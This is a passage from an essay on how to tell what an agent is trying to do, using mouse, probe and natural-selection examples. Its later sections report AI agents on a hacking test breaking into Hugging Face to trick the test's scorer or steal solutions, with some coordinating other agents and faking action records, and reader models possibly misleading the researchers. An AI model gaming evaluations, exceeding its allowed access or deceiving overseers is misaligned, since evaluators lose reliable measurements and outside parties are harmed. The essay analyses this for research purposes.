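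A map with the goal marked on it also doesn't show that the model wants to go there, because an agent that avoids a square needs to know where it is as much as one that seeks it. Comparing the agent's moves with its map shows whether it seeks or avoids the square, so it matters that the researchers trained the probe on the real contents of the grids.

Suppose we did the same with a crossed-nose mouse in the dark. Its map shows the cheese on the left whenever the cheese is on the right, so the probe would learn to translate "left" as "right". We would conclude that the mouse knew where the cheese was and was avoiding it. To avoid this mistake, we would have to train the probe with the light on, when we assume the mouse sees correctly, and then use it in the dark.

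| The mouse, in the dark | Moves towards the cheese | Moves towards where a probe trained in the dark puts the cheese | Moves towards where a probe trained in the light puts the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids the cheese | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| wants the cheese, smells it on the wrong side | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A probe trained on the truth can reveal beliefs that are sometimes wrong, but it can miss beliefs that are always wrong in the same way. These consistent errors are the most likely to make an agent look as if it has the opposite goal.

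### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a measure like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit equally well.

They use the mouse and the cheese to show how vague a goal can be. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want it now or later. It might be trying to satisfy its hunger or to stop other mice from eating. It might not represent cheese at all and just look for something yellow. These are all different goals, and we can always divide them further.

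Other agents make the distinction harder to draw. Suppose two mice are competing for the cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing or may be bad at following a scent. To decide which, the first mouse has to consider what the other expects it to think, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such calculations quickly become too large to carry out. The mouse alone in its corridor can't illustrate bluffing, because a bluffing mouse wants the cheese and deliberately moves away from it.

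Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful that an agent's goals can be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since the same goal can take many different forms in the weights.

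The experiment doesn't seem to support such a general conclusion. If one unit in a network multiplies its input by 2 and the next connection multiplies the result by 3, together they multiply the input by 6. Weights of −2 and −3 have the same effect. Networks that start from random weights can end up with either version, so the two may cancel out in a simple probe that adds up weights. As with the chess program, the sign of one number can't be interpreted without the rest of the mechanism. But networks that have learned different tasks do behave differently, and running each on a few examples would probably show which task it had learned.

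The argument from vagueness is harder to dismiss, because no experiment could exclude every alternative goal. But we often don't need to know an agent's exact goal to tell whether it wants X or wants to avoid it. Bringing the cheese leaves a mouse better off if it wants this cheese, any cheese or something yellow, and worse off if it wants to avoid cheese.

Judging an agent by its own beliefs also helps answer the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. If one description of the agent predicts its mistakes in a new maze and another doesn't, the difference depends on the agent and not just on our preferences. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if people state the assumptions behind them. However, this answer doesn't help with the negated pair, where the observer does have to supply the sign.

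### Reasons that agents write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives observers evidence that a mouse can't provide. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of their hacking skills. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's early account, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test.

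*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Nobody could have told from the break-in alone which of these motives the agents had.

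AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and labeled each agent with every motive it expressed.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| finding a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
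| following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have expressed both of the top two motives, so it is hard to tell from the labels alone which mattered more. The AI systems also judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues think these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could have reasons to read past attempts other than looking for a solution. They also didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

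Some of the agents' beliefs and actions support the conclusion. Many were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a solution to steal. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also run the programs it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, as we would expect if its stated reason was its real one.

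The readers may also be unreliable, because they were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of actions, although the fakes they found were small and obvious tests.

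Written reasoning is behaviour, like the patient's explanation of her full pill bottle. We have to assume that it helps produce the action, or has the same cause, to use it as evidence of a motive. That assumption is easier to accept here because the agents wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents wanted to disguise their reasoning. Reasoning that mentioned only good intentions would be weaker evidence, since an agent with bad intentions might write the same thing.

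Even sincere reasoning may not contain a definite motive. Many of the agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

### What selection favoured

An agent's history may show what the agent is for, even if it never succeeds. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argued that the function of an organism's part is, roughly, whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A deformed heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it.

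The theory doesn't require success to be common. The function of sperm cells is to fertilise an egg, even though nearly all of them die without doing so. The theory also makes the bird of prey that systematically misses an easy case. If its ancestors survived because their strikes killed prey, the function of its strikes is to kill, no matter how often it only wounds.

The theory can distinguish between two mice that behave identically. If a mouse's ancestors followed smells because this led them to food, its sense of smell is for finding food, and a crossed nose is a malfunction. If an experimenter had bred mice for many generations to avoid cheese, a mouse from that strain that avoided cheese would be doing what its ancestors survived by doing. History can also determine the purpose of the two chess programs when their wiring can't. Both are for winning if their programmers wanted them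 to win. But if somebody wanted a program that loses and reversed a sign by mistake, the program is a failure even if it wins every game.

This makes the answer depend on the past, which can seem odd. If a perfect copy of a mouse came into existence by chance, it would have no functions on this view, because it has no ancestors that selection favoured. Yet it would eat the same cheese and need the same help as the original.

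What selection favoured may also differ from what an individual wants. A man who has taken a vow of celibacy has reproductive organs with the usual function, but he isn't trying and failing to have children.

The history can also be ambiguous. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are usually flies. Selection favoured frogs that caught food, and they caught it by responding to small, dark, moving things. So when a frog snaps at a pellet thrown past it, whether it has made a mistake depends on whether we describe its target as food or as anything small, dark and moving. Millikan and Neander themselves disagreed about what a frog's visual system represents.

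Training a language model is also a kind of selection, because it strengthens whatever produced well-rewarded behaviour. This may explain why GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went for a key that opened nothing when researchers added one to its mazes. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. If so, the moves were mistakes under the instructions, but they followed a habit that training had rewarded.

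### A reward with the wrong sign

The training history of one OpenAI model supports opposite conclusions about what the model was trying to do. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to make GPT-2, an early language model, continue stories cheerfully. People compared possible continuations and chose the most positive one. A second model learned from their choices to give each continuation y a reward r(y). Training then adjusted GPT-2 to get a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original writing. Without the penalty, GPT-2 could have gotten a high reward for strings of words that no person would write.

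If ρ(y) is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to a continuation, and c is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(r(y) / c).

This is the Boltzmann formula, with 1/c in place of β and the original model's habits as the starting point.

While the researchers were asleep, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI notes that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for strange text. Reversing the whole reward would probably have turned that penalty into a bonus, and the second reversal made it a penalty again. The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and soon the model wrote nothing else.

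The formula shows how complete the change can be. Suppose there are three kinds of continuation and c is 0.5.

| Continuation | Reward | Original GPT-2 | After the intended training | After training with the reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheerful | 1 | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| neutral | 0 | 69% | 24% | 14% |
| sexually explicit | −3 | 1% | almost 0% | 85% |

The penalty still keeps gibberish rare. If the original GPT-2 would write a meaningless string once in a billion times, the string would appear less than once in ten million times after the reversed training, even with a reward of −3. The average reward falls from 0.27 for the original GPT-2 to about −2.5, so by the researchers' standard the model does far worse than if they had never trained it.

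The researchers wanted cheerful text, but the training signal favoured text with low ratings. The model therefore failed almost completely at what the researchers intended, while succeeding almost completely at what training rewarded. The theory of selected function was developed for organisms, which have no designer whose intentions could conflict with natural selection. Millikan does allow a tool to get its function from its maker's intentions, which would make this model a broken writer of cheerful stories, but judged only by what training rewarded, the model works as it should.

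The training signal seems to be the better guide to what the model is trying to do. The run never rewarded the model for being cheerful, so there is no reason to think it was trying to be cheerful and failing. More training or a more capable model would have made the text worse. The mouse with a crossed nose, by contrast, goes to the cheese as soon as somebody turns on the light. The designers' intentions are a better guide to whether something has gone wrong and who should fix it.

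Still, we can't tell from the training signal exactly what the model learned. It may have learned to write whatever people rate badly, or to write explicit text. Training rewarded both, just as selection favoured both catching flies and snapping at dark, moving things in frogs. If OpenAI had told people after training to rate explicit text highly, a model that had learned to write explicit text would have kept writing it. To find out which the model had learned, someone would have had to explain the new ratings to it and see whether its writing changed.

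The same research includes a milder case without a sign error. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 to summarise articles and asked people to penalise inaccurate summaries. The model mostly copied whole sentences, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new. Its summaries were accurate for 29 of the 30 articles the researchers checked. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but it is also easy to check, and people working quickly may have rewarded it for that reason. So the training may have favoured either accuracy, with copying as the means, or copying itself.

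The summaries rule out one crude version of the second explanation, that the model had simply learned to copy the beginning of an article. It began its summary with the first three words of a news article 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative preamble, so it had learned something more selective.
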